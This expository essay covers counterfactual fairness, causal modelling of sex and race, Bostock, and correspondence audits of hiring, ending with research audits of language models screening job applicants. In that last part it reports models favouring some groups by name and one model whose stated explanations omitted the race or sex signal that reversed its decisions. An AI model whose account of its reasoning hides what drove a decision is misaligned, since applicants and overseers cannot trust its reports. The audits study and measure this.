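
In Model 1, V might be ability, which helps men and women equally. In Model 2, V might be a tentative style of writing, which the graders reward in women and penalize in men. We could not distinguish the two models even by assigning sex at random, and the same is true of the two accounts of whom people would be attracted to.

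Suppose an employer adds 10 points to women's scores and hires everyone who reaches 75. A woman who scores 70 gets the job. Under Model 1, she would have scored 80 as a man and still got the job, so the rule is counterfactually fair. Under Model 2, she would have scored 60 as a man and been rejected, so the rule is unfair. No data on sex and scores could show which verdict is right.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) gives a more general version. Silva, who co-proposed counterfactual fairness, uses two variables for each person: the score they would get as a man and the score they would get as a woman. Data can show the average and spread of each variable, but not the correlation between them, which is +1 in Model 1 and −1 in Model 2. Silva suggests reporting a range of answers when the data do not determine a single answer.

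The attribute-flip test avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the woman would have scored as a man, so the employer's rule fails the test under both models.

### People missing from the data

The law-school survey covers only people who went to college, took the entrance test and went on to law school. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, argue that this selection undermines the usual causal models, which assume that the background variables are independent of sex. Under that assumption, the men in the data, had they been born female, would on average look like the women in the data, and every one of those men would still have gone to college and applied to law school. The assumption would be absurd for the 1950s, when many of the men who went to college would not have gone had they been women.

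Fawkes and colleagues derive a numerical check. Suppose women are half as likely as men to appear in a dataset. The usual models can be right only if every woman was half as likely to appear as she would have been as a man. Since nobody's chance can exceed 100 percent, no woman's chance of appearing could then exceed 50 percent. They calculated this limit for three popular datasets:

| Dataset | Highest chance of appearing that any woman may have |
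|---|---|
| Adult (incomes from the 1994 US census) | 47.5 percent |
| Law school | 75.3 percent |
| German credit | 42.1 percent |

The Adult dataset violates the limit. It includes everyone in the census records who meets a few fixed conditions, such as working at least some hours and earning more than 100 dollars, so a woman who meets them is certain to appear. So no model of the usual kind can give correct counterfactuals for it.

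The check is less decisive for the law-school data because nobody knows how likely a given woman was to appear in it. Fawkes and colleagues rely there on the argument that sex and grades both affect who applies. They assume that sex at birth is close to random in the whole population, but they do not assume this about race, for which they think the usual models are even less plausible.

Selection can also make a correction too small. Fawkes and colleagues consider law-school applicants with a disability that halves the time they can study. Suppose people would score 60, 70, 80 or 90 in equal numbers without the disability, the disability lowers each score by 20 points, and only people who score at least 60 apply. Applicants without the disability average 75. Applicants with it score 60 or 70 and average 65, so the gap in the data is 10 points, half the true effect. A disabled applicant who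 scores 70 would have scored 90 without the disability, but the Level 3 correction adds only 10 points, for a corrected score of 80.

Silva replies that counterfactual fairness does recognize such applicants. If the disability never raises anyone's score, a sensible fair prediction ranks them at least as high as applicants without the disability who have the same score. In the example it does, since 80 is more than 70. But Silva's argument concerns a correct causal model, while Fawkes and colleagues worry about models fitted to selected data. Silva agrees that selection is a serious problem and thinks Fawkes and colleagues could have pressed the point further.

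Finding the graph from data does not avoid these difficulties. Zuo and colleagues had to assume no selection bias, because the search algorithms they used work poorly when it is present.

### Whether counterfactual fairness is just demographic parity

Individual counterfactuals are hard to verify, so counterfactual fairness may only equalize groups in practice. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are essentially equivalent.

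They first prove that a counterfactually fair prediction satisfies demographic parity if the background variables are independent of the protected attribute. Changing someone's group does not affect the distribution of their prediction, and the groups have the same mix of background variables, so the groups must also have the same mix of predictions. Silva accepts this for predictors that use only such background variables. But a fair predictor may also use features that are correlated with the attribute without being its effects. Fawkes and colleagues show that if people enter the data selectively, even a truly fair predictor may give the groups different rates.

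The other half of the argument is more controversial. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and define its output as the background variable. The prediction then depends only on a background variable, so it is counterfactually fair in the resulting model. Silva objects that calling the output a background variable does not make it unaffected by sex. The employer who adds 10 points to women's scores hires half of each sex under both Model 1 and Model 2, but is counterfactually fair only under Model 1.

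Rosenblatt and Witter consider a designer who can choose the causal model. Their proof works under that assumption, but the same assumption would let an employer justify almost anything. An employer who hired the best 20 percent of men and a random 20 percent of women could choose a model in which this was fair. Silva is right that a rejected woman wants to know what would have happened in the real world, not in a model the employer designed to suit its rule.

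Their experiments are more useful than this proof. They used the law-school data to compare the methods of Kusner and colleagues with a simple alternative. The alternative finds a student's percentile within their own group and gives them the grade at that percentile among all students. It had an error of 0.921, compared with 0.936 for the Level 2 method and 0.908 for Level 3. It also never changed the order of students within a group, whereas the other two methods often did.

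The Level 3 predictions clearly failed demographic parity. If the predictions had the same distribution in every group, differences this large would occur by chance less than once in a trillion times. Kusner and colleagues had pointed out that their Level 3 assumptions imply demographic parity, and that data could therefore prove those assumptions wrong. This result counts against the assumption that the parts of grades and test scores not explained by race and sex are independent of race and sex. It may also help explain why the same kind of model seemed to overcorrect for race in Alvarez and Ruggieri's work.

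Anthis and Veitch give a more careful account of when counterfactual fairness matches a group criterion. The answer depends on how bias entered the data:

- If the recorded outcome is wrong more often for one group, it matches demographic parity. For example, police may record more of one group's crimes although both groups commit crimes equally often.
- If people enter the data partly because of their outcome, it matches equalized odds, which requires equal rates of favorable predictions among people with the same outcome. For example, sick people and rich people may both be more likely to have lab tests.
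- If people enter the data partly because of their other features, it matches calibration, which requires people with the same prediction to have the same rate of actual outcomes in each group. For example, a bank may have records only for people whose finances and race led them to choose that bank.

They checked this on the Adult data by adding an invented protected attribute and each kind of bias. In each case, the gap between groups was at most 0.004 on the matching criterion and ranged from 0.08 to 0.82 on the other two.

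The result depends on the strong assumption that, once we know a person's group, the features that the group affects tell us nothing more about the outcome. This fails for Maria if experience makes people better at their jobs, because sex affected her experience. Anthis and Veitch also rule out effects that happen to cancel exactly, as in the case of the clerk with the coin.

The dispute matters for *Bostock* because the Court refused to accept equal treatment of groups as a defense. A company would be offering the same defense if it showed that its software was counterfactually fair only under a causal model chosen to fit equal group rates. Unequal rates do not prove intentional discrimination either. Anthis and Veitch cite *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that racial disparities in death sentences were not enough to show that race had influenced a particular case.

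### When the only fair rule is a lottery

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different objection. They prove that counterfactual fairness can require a college to admit everyone with the same probability, whatever their qualifications. Their theorem applies to decisions based on recorded features, such as race and test scores, and assumes that any applicant might have had any possible score if their race had been different.

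The earlier test, which lowers women's scores by 10 points while luck adds or subtracts another 5, shows how the proof works. A woman who scores 70 has an ability of 75 or 85. As a man with new luck, she might have scored 70, 80 or 90. If the employer is certain to hire her, counterfactual fairness requires that it also be certain to hire her as a man, so it must hire every man who scores 70, 80 or 90.

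But a man who scores 70 may have an ability of only 65, and as a woman he might have scored 50. The employer therefore has to hire every woman who scores 50 as well. Repeating the argument eventually covers every score. The same reasoning applies to a lottery if we start with the applicants who have the best chance of being hired. A person's chance must equal the average of their possible chances in the other group, and that average can equal the highest chance only if every chance in it is that high.

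The theorem makes an exception for features that the protected attribute does not affect. If race has no effect on applicants' ages, the college may admit people by age, but it must still ignore their test scores.

The conclusion also fails if changing a person's group always shifts their score by the same amount. If the woman's luck stays the same when her sex changes, she would have scored exactly 80 as a man. The employer can then use a cutoff of 65 for women and 75 for men, as in the original ability rule. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such constant shifts are rare in practice. But no experiment can show whether luck stays the same in the counterfactual either, so we may be unable to tell whether a useful fair rule exists.

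A second, broader theorem applies to decision-makers who all want qualified students but give different weight to diversity. For almost every possible population and any counterfactually fair rule, there is another rule that admits no more people and that all of these decision-makers would prefer. The proof excludes special cases such as exact constant shifts. In a simulation with 100,000 applicants, the best counterfactually fair rule was a lottery, and another rule could have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

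Silva does not answer these theorems directly but distinguishes predictions from decisions. A college could predict each applicant's grades in a counterfactually fair way, then consider other goals, such as diversity, when it decides whom to admit. This distinction helps explain the criterion's purpose, but it does not justify using the criterion to test the final decision, which is what an applicant would challenge. Silva also questions whether actual outcomes are the right goal. A business owner may be more likely to default on a loan because of local prejudice against the owner's ethnic group, and Silva suggests that society could share the cost of such failures instead of letting banks refuse the loans.

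Anthis and Veitch reply that if the data are biased, a fair predictor may look less accurate on those data but be more accurate in an unbiased population. In their experiment with wrongly recorded outcomes, the fair predictor was 77.0 percent accurate on the biased data, compared with 82.8 percent for an unrestricted predictor. On unbiased data, the fair predictor was 82.0 percent accurate, compared with 80.3 percent for the unrestricted one. This answers the objection only where we have good reason to think the recorded outcomes are wrong and know how they went wrong.

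Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that the best rules in their setting use a cutoff for each group, and these cutoffs may differ. An employer who used different cutoffs for different groups on a test would violate section 703(l), so US employers cannot legally use some of the rules that beat counterfactually fair ones in the theorem.

The lottery result does not extend to a rule that forbids only the direct path from race to the decision. Under such a rule, an applicant's test score stays the same when their race changes, and the theorem requires only that people with the same score have the same chance. An ordinary score cutoff that ignores race meets this requirement and also passes the attribute-flip test.

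## Whether sex and race can be single variables in a causal graph

Every causal graph so far has had a single variable for sex or race, and every test based on one has changed that variable and traced the effects. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that this rests on a mistake about what sex is. In their view, many things the graphs show as effects of sex, such as the subjects women choose to study, are constitutive features of sex, meaning that they are part of being a woman or a man.

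Suppose Ruth speaks up in meetings and her manager marks her down as abrasive. He rewards men who speak up and marks down men who hold back. The company promotes everyone he rates at 70 or more:

| | Speaks up | Holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 60 | 80 |
| Man | 80 | 60 |

A man who spoke up as Ruth does would get 80 and a promotion, but a man who held back, defying the manager's expectations of men, would get 60, as she did.

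### The argument from modularity

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument has five steps:

1. A causal graph assumes modularity, which means that one can alter each of its mechanisms without altering the others.
2. A graph with arrows from sex to people's choices and treatment therefore assumes that sex exists, and keeps its meaning, apart from those choices and that treatment.
3. Many of these supposed effects are in fact constitutive features of sex.
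4. Changing a constitutive feature changes what sex means, so no intervention can change one and leave the other as it was.
5. Such graphs therefore misdescribe sex, and the direct and indirect effects that researchers calculate from them can't settle what counts as discrimination.

Researchers rely on modularity whenever they separate direct from indirect effects. The graph for Ruth's company is:

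Sex → Speaking up → Rating, with a further arrow Sex → Rating

Suppose 20 percent of the women speak up and 80 percent of the men do. A researcher wants to know how the women would fare if they spoke up as often as the men. Changing the first arrow doesn't change how the manager rates women who speak up, so the graph implies that 80 percent of the women would get 60. But the women's silence and the manager's reaction may both come from a shared expectation that women should defer. If women spoke up as often as men, that expectation might fade, and the manager might rate everyone at 70. In that case, the two mechanisms would not be separate, and the researcher's answer would be wrong.

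The third step is the controversial one, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain it with religion. Attending Sunday Mass is part of what being Catholic is, much as hydrogen atoms are part of a water molecule, and neither causes the other. An individual Catholic can stop going to Mass, but if all Catholics replaced it with Saturday services at a synagogue, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, and we would have no reason to expect it to have the same effects. They think sex works similarly. In our society, they write, mathematics is "a male-y thing", and this is part of what being male or female means.

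Hu and Kohler-Hausmann rely mainly on a comparison with earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational and unkind, but this isn't the kind of wrong we mean by sex discrimination, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. It would become that kind of wrong if schools also steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a group that can be wronged in this way must have more in common than a physical trait.

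The earlobe example shows that social patterns can explain why a trait deserves protection, but not that the patterns are part of the trait. A government may ban lead paint because lead harms children's brains, but the harm is an effect of lead, not part of what lead is. Someone could accept everything Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say about earlobes and still treat sex as a physical trait with unjust effects.

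The argument also depends on how many people change their behavior. If only Ruth changes how she behaves, the expectation that women should defer remains, and we can sensibly ask how her manager would treat her. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that individuals can change in this way, but reply that causal graphs are supposed to describe general relations in society. This is a good objection to a graph that predicts the results of a large social reform, but a weaker one to a claim about one employee.

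### Constitutive diagrams

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose adding a constitutive diagram, which would show the practices, beliefs and social relations that make up a category. For Ruth's company, it might connect being a woman with the expectation that women defer, the jobs people consider suitable for women, and who looks after children. Its lines would not run from earlier causes to later effects.

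An auditor could use the diagram to check whether a practice relies on any part of it. The manager's ratings do, because they punish Ruth for defying the expectation that women defer. The auditor could also ask how the meaning of sex would change if part of the diagram changed, for example if companies stopped penalizing assertive women. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add that the auditor would still need a moral argument that the practice is wrong, because not every practice that relies on sex is wrong.

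They describe these diagrams only in outline and don't say how to decide what belongs in one. They also don't explain how an auditor would use a diagram to measure a difference such as the 20 points between Ruth and a man who said the same things.

### Identical résumés and identical skirts

Kohler-Hausmann made an earlier argument about race in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019). The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy, who is Black, puts on white makeup and gets a free newspaper from a shop. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that the shop would have charged him without the makeup, but denies that this counterfactual is what makes the shop's conduct discrimination. A shop that gave free newspapers only to people without freckles would also treat people differently because of their skin, but freckles don't have the social meaning that race does.

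She argues that discrimination is a thick ethical concept, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for a concept that both describes and evaluates an act. Chivalry is another example. To recognize racial discrimination, we need to know what race means in a particular society and judge which treatment is fair given that meaning.

Whether race or sex can be a single variable affects how we should interpret audit studies, in which researchers present employers with matched applicants who differ in race or sex. Kohler-Hausmann argues that these studies can't isolate the effect of race, though researchers often say they do, because the same credential can mean different things for applicants of different races. Segregation left many cities with schools of unequal quality, so an employer may read the same high school diploma differently for a Black applicant and a white one. If the Black applicant's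 diploma came from a mostly white school, the employer would infer something different again. She still regards audits as good evidence of discrimination, because most people agree that applicants with those credentials deserve the same treatment.

In her example about sex, a man and a woman apply for jobs with identical résumés, wearing identical skirts. If employers prefer the woman, changing the applicant's sex changes the outcome, just as it does for Ruth. Yet some people who would condemn Ruth's manager would excuse these employers, because they think a workplace may expect men and women to dress differently. The counterfactual has the same form in both cases, so it can't explain why these people judge them differently. This is a strong argument that passing the but-for test isn't sufficient for discrimination, a point the Court in *Bostock* also accepted.

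### Questions to answer before changing a social category

Kasirzadeh and Smart draw on both of these arguments in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. They set out ten kinds of assumption that anyone who uses counterfactuals about social categories should make explicit. The main questions are:

- What is the category, and why adopt this view of it instead of another?
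- Whose knowledge of the category does the designer rely on?
- Would a different method of evaluating the counterfactual give a different answer?
- What stays the same about the person, and what justifies keeping it the same?
- What is lost in turning the category into a variable?
- Could the chosen view of the category do harm?

An auditor at Ruth's company would have to say whether "woman" refers to Ruth's body, to how her manager sees her, or to the expectations that come with being a woman. The auditor would also have to justify keeping her conduct the same, since a man who speaks up gets 80 and a man who holds back gets 60. The questions make these choices visible but provide no standard for judging whether the answers are good enough.

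Kasirzadeh and Smart go further and suggest that counterfactual fairness may make sense only if race is a biological attribute, a view they reject. Part of their argument assumes that counterfactual fairness keeps everything else about the person the same. This is a common misdescription, so that part applies to the attribute-flip test instead. But they also ask how we know which features do not causally depend on the category, a question that anyone who uses counterfactual fairness has to answer.

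### An intervention on sex as shorthand

Kusner and colleagues think it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They call an intervention on race or sex a "notational shortcut" for several more specific interventions, each of which might be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For example, randomizing the names on job applications changes how employers perceive applicants' race.

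For Ruth, the interventions might include changing the name on the meeting transcript, her voice, and how her teachers reacted when she spoke in class. With a man's name and voice and the same words, she would get 80. Different reactions from her teachers might have changed what she said in the meeting, or whether she spoke at all. Under the shorthand, "had Ruth been a man" therefore has a meaning only once someone has listed the interventions. Counterfactual fairness requires the whole list because it covers every effect of sex, whereas an experiment with names tests one item on it.

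### Changing what the employer perceives

In 2011, the statisticians James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying only the effect of a decision-maker's perception of a person's race or sex. As Kohler-Hausmann explains, they treat this perception as the cause and date it to the moment of the encounter. Researchers don't have to imagine changing the person's race or work out how that person's life would have gone, because everything before the encounter is treated as fixed. The method therefore leaves out earlier unfairness, and Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that using it requires being willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for that unfairness.

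Ruth's case suits this method well. A researcher could show managers the same transcript with a woman's or a man's name and compare their ratings. The method assumes that how a manager perceives the speaker's sex doesn't matter, so hearing a voice should have the same effect as reading a name.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, reply that perceiving someone's race also changes how people perceive everything else about them. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. She shows people a scene in which a woman moves her lips and waves a small stick, and varies whether the woman has warts and a pointed hat. Some viewers see a witch casting a spell, while others see a woman talking to herself. Similarly, psychology research has found that people were more likely to interpret a push as violent when they took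 the person pushing to be Black.

This matters in practice because researchers often hold constant what a decision-maker has recorded. Suppose the manager writes "abrasive" about Ruth and "decisive" about a man who said the same thing. He also calls some men "abrasive" because they shouted, and scores them 60. A researcher who compares Ruth with these men will find no effect of sex, but comparing her with men who said the same words will show a 20-point effect.

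The solution is to hold constant what people said instead of how the manager described it. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann don't claim that such tests are impossible, but they ask researchers to state what they think a perception of race includes and which similarities between people entitle them to equal treatment.

### Dividing the attribute into parts

In 2016, Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested treating race as a "bundle of sticks" made up of elements such as a person's name, dialect and neighborhood. A researcher can change one stick without changing the person's entire race. Kohler-Hausmann objects that the sticks may get their meaning from the way they fit together, so changing one could alter the effects of the others.

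At Ruth's company, the effect of a name on a woman's rating depends on her conduct. Giving a man's name to a woman who speaks up raises her rating by 20 points, but giving one to a woman who holds back lowers it by 20. Since only 20 percent of the women speak up, changing all their names would lower their average rating by 12 points, from 76 to 64. An auditor who reported only this average would conclude that the manager favors women, even though Ruth lost a promotion because he penalized her for being an assertive woman.

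*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* uses the idea of components to answer the modularity argument. Its first example is a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. We can say that the bird pecks because an object is red or because it is crimson. These claims belong in separate models, one of colors and one of shades, because changing an object's color also changes its shade. Similarly, race can go in one model and the features that make it up in another, and modularity has to hold only within each model.

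A rule then connects the two models by specifying which combinations of features count as which race. The simpler model is accurate if every detailed way of making the same change has the same effect, a condition the paper calls causal consistency. The bird example meets this condition because the bird stops pecking whether crimson changes to cyan or scarlet changes to turquoise.

This is the best reply to the modularity argument because it accepts that race has constitutive features and still treats race as a cause. However, the connecting rule can determine the result. If the rule for sex covers name, voice and appearance, and treats speaking up as a separate variable, then every way of changing a woman who speaks up into a man adds 20 points to the rating. If the rule instead counts speaking up as part of what makes someone a man or a woman, the simpler model has no separate variable for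 conduct. It then groups women rated 60 with women rated 80, so sex has no single effect on ratings. The paper acknowledges that choosing the rule takes moral judgment as well as facts.

The paper also distinguishes two causal explanations of such a decision. One is Ruth's own sex, since a man who said the same things would have got 80. The other is the norm that women should defer, since without it the manager would have had no reason to mark her down. A lawsuit requires the first explanation, while constitutive diagrams are better suited to the second.

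### Causes that nobody can change

Clark and Madelyn Glymour defended race and sex as causes in a 2014 commentary. They and others, including the economist James Heckman, hold that something can be a cause even if nobody can change it. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger compares race with smoking. Researchers aren't allowed to make people smoke, but they can still learn the effects of smoking by comparing similar people who do and don't. Kohler-Hausmann doesn't dispute this point about practical limits, but she objects that we can't coherently describe a change in a person's race that leaves everything else about the person the same.

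Weinberger argued in 2022 that names and similar cues are signals of race. On this view, they come after race in the causal graph and are not part of race, so a researcher can change a signal without changing race. The same reasoning is plausible for sex and the name Ruth, because being called Ruth does not make someone a woman.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* objects that Weinberger would also have to treat education, social position and everything else that might make up race as signals. Race would then consist of little more than appearance and ancestry, the view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. This is a fair criticism of a general theory of race, but a researcher who changes only a name needs only the name to be a signal. The name may also change how the manager interprets everything else Ruth says, but that is part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

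### Counterfactuals that keep a person's group the same

Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, avoid the dispute by never changing anyone's sex or race. They use backtracking counterfactuals, which keep every mechanism in the model the same and identify what different starting conditions would have produced a different outcome. Because no mechanism is changed, the method does not need modularity.

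In their main example, an employer hires everyone from the majority group but hires people from the minority group only if they are qualified. A minority applicant has one way to get the job, while majority applicants can get it with or without qualifications. To turn this into a test, the designer chooses an opportunity set S, which contains the changeable features that represent a person's opportunities. A rule gives groups equal counterfactual opportunity if, for every outcome y and all groups g and g′,

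P(S* | Ŷ* = y, G = g) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y, G = g′)

The asterisks mark values in the imagined alternative. Suppose S records whether a person is qualified, and half of each group is qualified in the imagined alternatives. All the minority applicants who get the job in those alternatives are qualified, but only half of the majority applicants who get it are, so the rule fails.

Ruth's manager also fails if S stands for whether a person speaks up. In the alternatives where people are promoted, all the women hold back and all the men speak up. This shows what is wrong with his ratings, and we don't need to know what Ruth would have been like as a man to see it.

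Bynum and colleagues also define a criterion based on effort, which compares how much each group would have to change to get a different outcome. To get a promotion, a woman without one has to stop speaking up and a man without one has to start, so the manager meets this criterion if these changes are equally hard. In its example of Hannah and Bob, the Court in *Bostock* refused to accept this kind of balance as a defense.

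A rule that treats everyone alike can also fail the opportunity criterion. Bynum and colleagues simulated a hiring process in which one qualification was unequally distributed between age groups. When the opportunity set included that qualification, every predictor failed the individual version of the criterion, and they note that even a random predictor would. On the law-school data, all four models they tried failed when the set included the entrance test score, including one that was counterfactually fair. An employer who chooses at random has not caused the inequality, so failure in these cases reflects unfairness in society. The designer can avoid the failure by leaving the feature out of the set, but must first decide that the inequality is acceptable.

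### Whether Bostock avoids the problem

The Court in *Bostock* avoided most of these difficulties by assuming that sex meant only the biological distinction and asking only what the employer would have done. If sex is biological, the expectation that women defer is a fact about Ruth's workplace and not part of her sex. We can imagine a man saying the same things to her manager, whose expectations of men and women stay the same. The man gets 80, so Ruth's sex is a but-for cause of her losing the promotion.

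Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could reply that a purely biological definition makes sex discrimination no worse than a dislike of attached earlobes. But a court doesn't have to explain why sex deserves protection, because Congress included it in Title VII. It also doesn't matter that the manager is reacting to social expectations instead of Ruth's chromosomes, because the but-for test depends only on whether her sex made a difference.

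But defining sex biologically doesn't settle how to describe what stays the same when sex is changed. The manager could say that he marks down anyone who defies the expectations of their sex, so Ruth should be compared with a man who holds back. This is one reason Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann think the test is indeterminate without a theory of wrongful treatment. Ruth would still have a strong case, because Gorsuch's example of the mechanics and secretaries rules out the manager's comparison and Alito's concession about stereotypes also favors her. The man in the skirt would have a less certain case, because the Court declined to decide how its ruling applies to dress codes.

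Counterfactual fairness can also define sex biologically, which would weaken the constitutive argument against it. But it still has to account for the effects of sex over a person's whole life. If the two years Maria lost to childcare were an effect of her sex, the model has to estimate how much childcare she would have done as a man. If caring for children is part of what being a woman means in her society, it is unclear whether the model should change that. The but-for test avoids both problems because it leaves Maria's experience unchanged.

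## Audits that change names and other signals of group membership

Researchers can run something close to the but-for test on real employers. In a correspondence audit, they send employers invented applications that match except for a signal of group membership, usually a name, and they assign the signal at random. If callback rates differ between the groups by more than chance would explain, the signal caused the difference.

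Suppose a researcher sends Maria's résumé, which lists seven years of experience, to 1,000 employers, and sends the same résumé under the name Mark to another 1,000. If 100 employers call Maria and 130 call Mark, the man's name raises the chance of a callback by 3 percentage points on average. This leaves out the effect of having lived as a woman, because Maria would have had nine years of experience if she had been a man, but Mark's résumé also lists seven. Even an audit that found no gap would therefore not show that the employers' hiring was counterfactually fair. The researcher also can't tell which of the employers who ignored Maria would have called Mark, because each employer saw only one of the two résumés.

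### Names on résumés

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 résumés. They usually sent four résumés per ad, two stronger and two weaker. In each pair, they gave one résumé a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 percent of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate about as much as eight more years of experience did.

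The gap was 2.3 points among the weaker résumés and 4.1 points among the stronger ones, so an audit that used only weaker résumés would have reported little more than half the gap that stronger applicants faced.

Bertrand and Mullainathan point out that they assigned names, not race. Some employers may not have noticed the names, and many Black Americans don't have a distinctively Black one. A name might also suggest social class, but they found little relationship between a name's callback rate and how educated the mothers were who chose it. (Kohler-Hausmann's objection, that the same credentials can mean different things for applicants of different races, would remain even if names signaled race perfectly.)

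Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. The companies contacted about 25 percent of applicants with distinctively white names and 23 percent of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points after adjusting for other characteristics. Because they applied for up to 125 jobs at each company, they could also study companies individually. They identified 23 as discriminating against Black applicants, of which only about one should be a false positive.

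Men and women had almost exactly the same chance of being contacted on average because some companies favored men, others favored women, and these preferences canceled out. An auditor who looked only at the overall average would have missed the discrimination in both directions.

### Signals that an applicant is gay

In 2011, the sociologist András Tilcsik published the field experiment that most closely parallels *Bostock*. He sent pairs of résumés from invented male graduates to 1,769 job openings in the United States. One résumé in each pair listed experience in a gay student organization. The other listed experience in a left-wing student group, so that a difference in callbacks would not simply reflect employers' reactions to the applicant's politics. Employers called back 7.2 percent of the apparently gay applicants and 11.5 percent of the others.

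Kline and colleagues added a similar signal after the *Bostock* ruling. A tenth of their later résumés listed membership in a high school LGBTQ club, and another tenth listed a political or academic club. The contact rate was 0.5 percentage points lower for résumés listing the LGBTQ club. That difference could easily be chance, and the results rule out an average penalty as large as the one Tilcsik found. White applicants who listed the LGBTQ club faced a penalty of 1.6 points, but Black applicants did not.

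The difference between the two studies is not good evidence of *Bostock*'s effect. Tilcsik studied graduates, while Kline and colleagues studied applicants for entry-level jobs at very large companies, and a high-school club may be a weaker signal than a leading role in a student organization. Kline and colleagues also have no results for this signal from before the ruling.

Ahmed, Andersson and Hammarstedt used a more direct signal in Sweden. For *Are homosexuals discriminated against in the hiring process?* (2011), they sent one application each to about 4,000 employers in ten occupations. The applicant, Erik or Maria Johansson, mentioned enjoying time with "my wife" or "my husband". The researchers found discrimination against both gay men and lesbians, but only in the private sector. The gay man faced it in male-dominated occupations, such as construction, and the lesbian in female-dominated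 ones, such as nursing.

### Language models as recruiters

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now screen job applicants too. They are easier to audit than people because a researcher can submit the same application under two names and see both decisions. Early audits produced conflicting results. According to *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026), Wilson and Caliskan found in 2024 that résumé screening with language models reproduced many of the race and gender disparities of older hiring software. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an audit of more than 750,000 prompts in which the models favored white women's names.

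Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models released between 2023 and 2026. They paired 6,006 real job postings with invented applicants and told each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no". For race, each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name. Some of the gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
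|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.12 in favor of white names | 1.92 in favor of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favor of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favor of Black names | 2.12 in favor of women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.67 in favor of Black names | 0.18 in favor of women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had almost the same racial gap as the human employers in the study by Kline and colleagues. None of the thirteen later models significantly favored white names, and nine significantly favored Black names. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers trying to train bias out of their models first overcorrected and then moved toward neutrality. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, and only one of their models dates from 2023.

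The averages also hide many pairs in which a model's answer changed with the name. These pairs matter because Title VII protects individuals, not groups. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different answers in 1,396 of its 24,024 pairs, favoring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. The gap of 2.12 points is the difference between those last two counts as a share of all pairs. Every later model, including those with no clear gap, gave different answers in at least 547 pairs.

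Race may not have caused all 547 reversals. Replacing one typically white name with another might also change the answer for a borderline applicant. An auditor can check by swapping names within a group. If Emily and Anne get different answers as often as Emily and Lakisha do, the model is unstable, but the reversals aren't evidence that race affects its answers.

### How realistic details change the result

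Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that a model can pass a simple audit and fail a more realistic one. They gave models real résumés with different names and instructions not to discriminate. The models showed almost no bias when the prompt contained little other information, but bias appeared when the researchers added details that a real recruiter might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture.

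GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points when given details about Meta. The gap for a smaller model, Mistral Small 24B, grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever added context produced bias, it favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The bias persisted when the researchers deleted phrases about diversity from Meta's description.

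The effects were hard to predict. When the leading models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the bias under Meta's description disappeared, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. In one setup, changing the signal of race or sex reversed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés. None of its explanations mentioned race or sex, so reading them would not have revealed the problem.

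### Identical applications and disguised ones

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether the form of an audit could explain conflicting results. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

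They did not find the reversal. They planned 36 comparisons between groups, and one or two would probably have looked significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance alone. After correcting for this, they found no significant differences. In hiring, Black names received ratings 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the advantage in the earlier study, and shortlisting rates differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

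These results come from only twelve invented applicants in each area. To see how small a bias they could detect, the researchers added artificial biases to the triage rankings. They measured an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. The audit is therefore good evidence against large biases in the conditions it tested, but weaker evidence against small ones.

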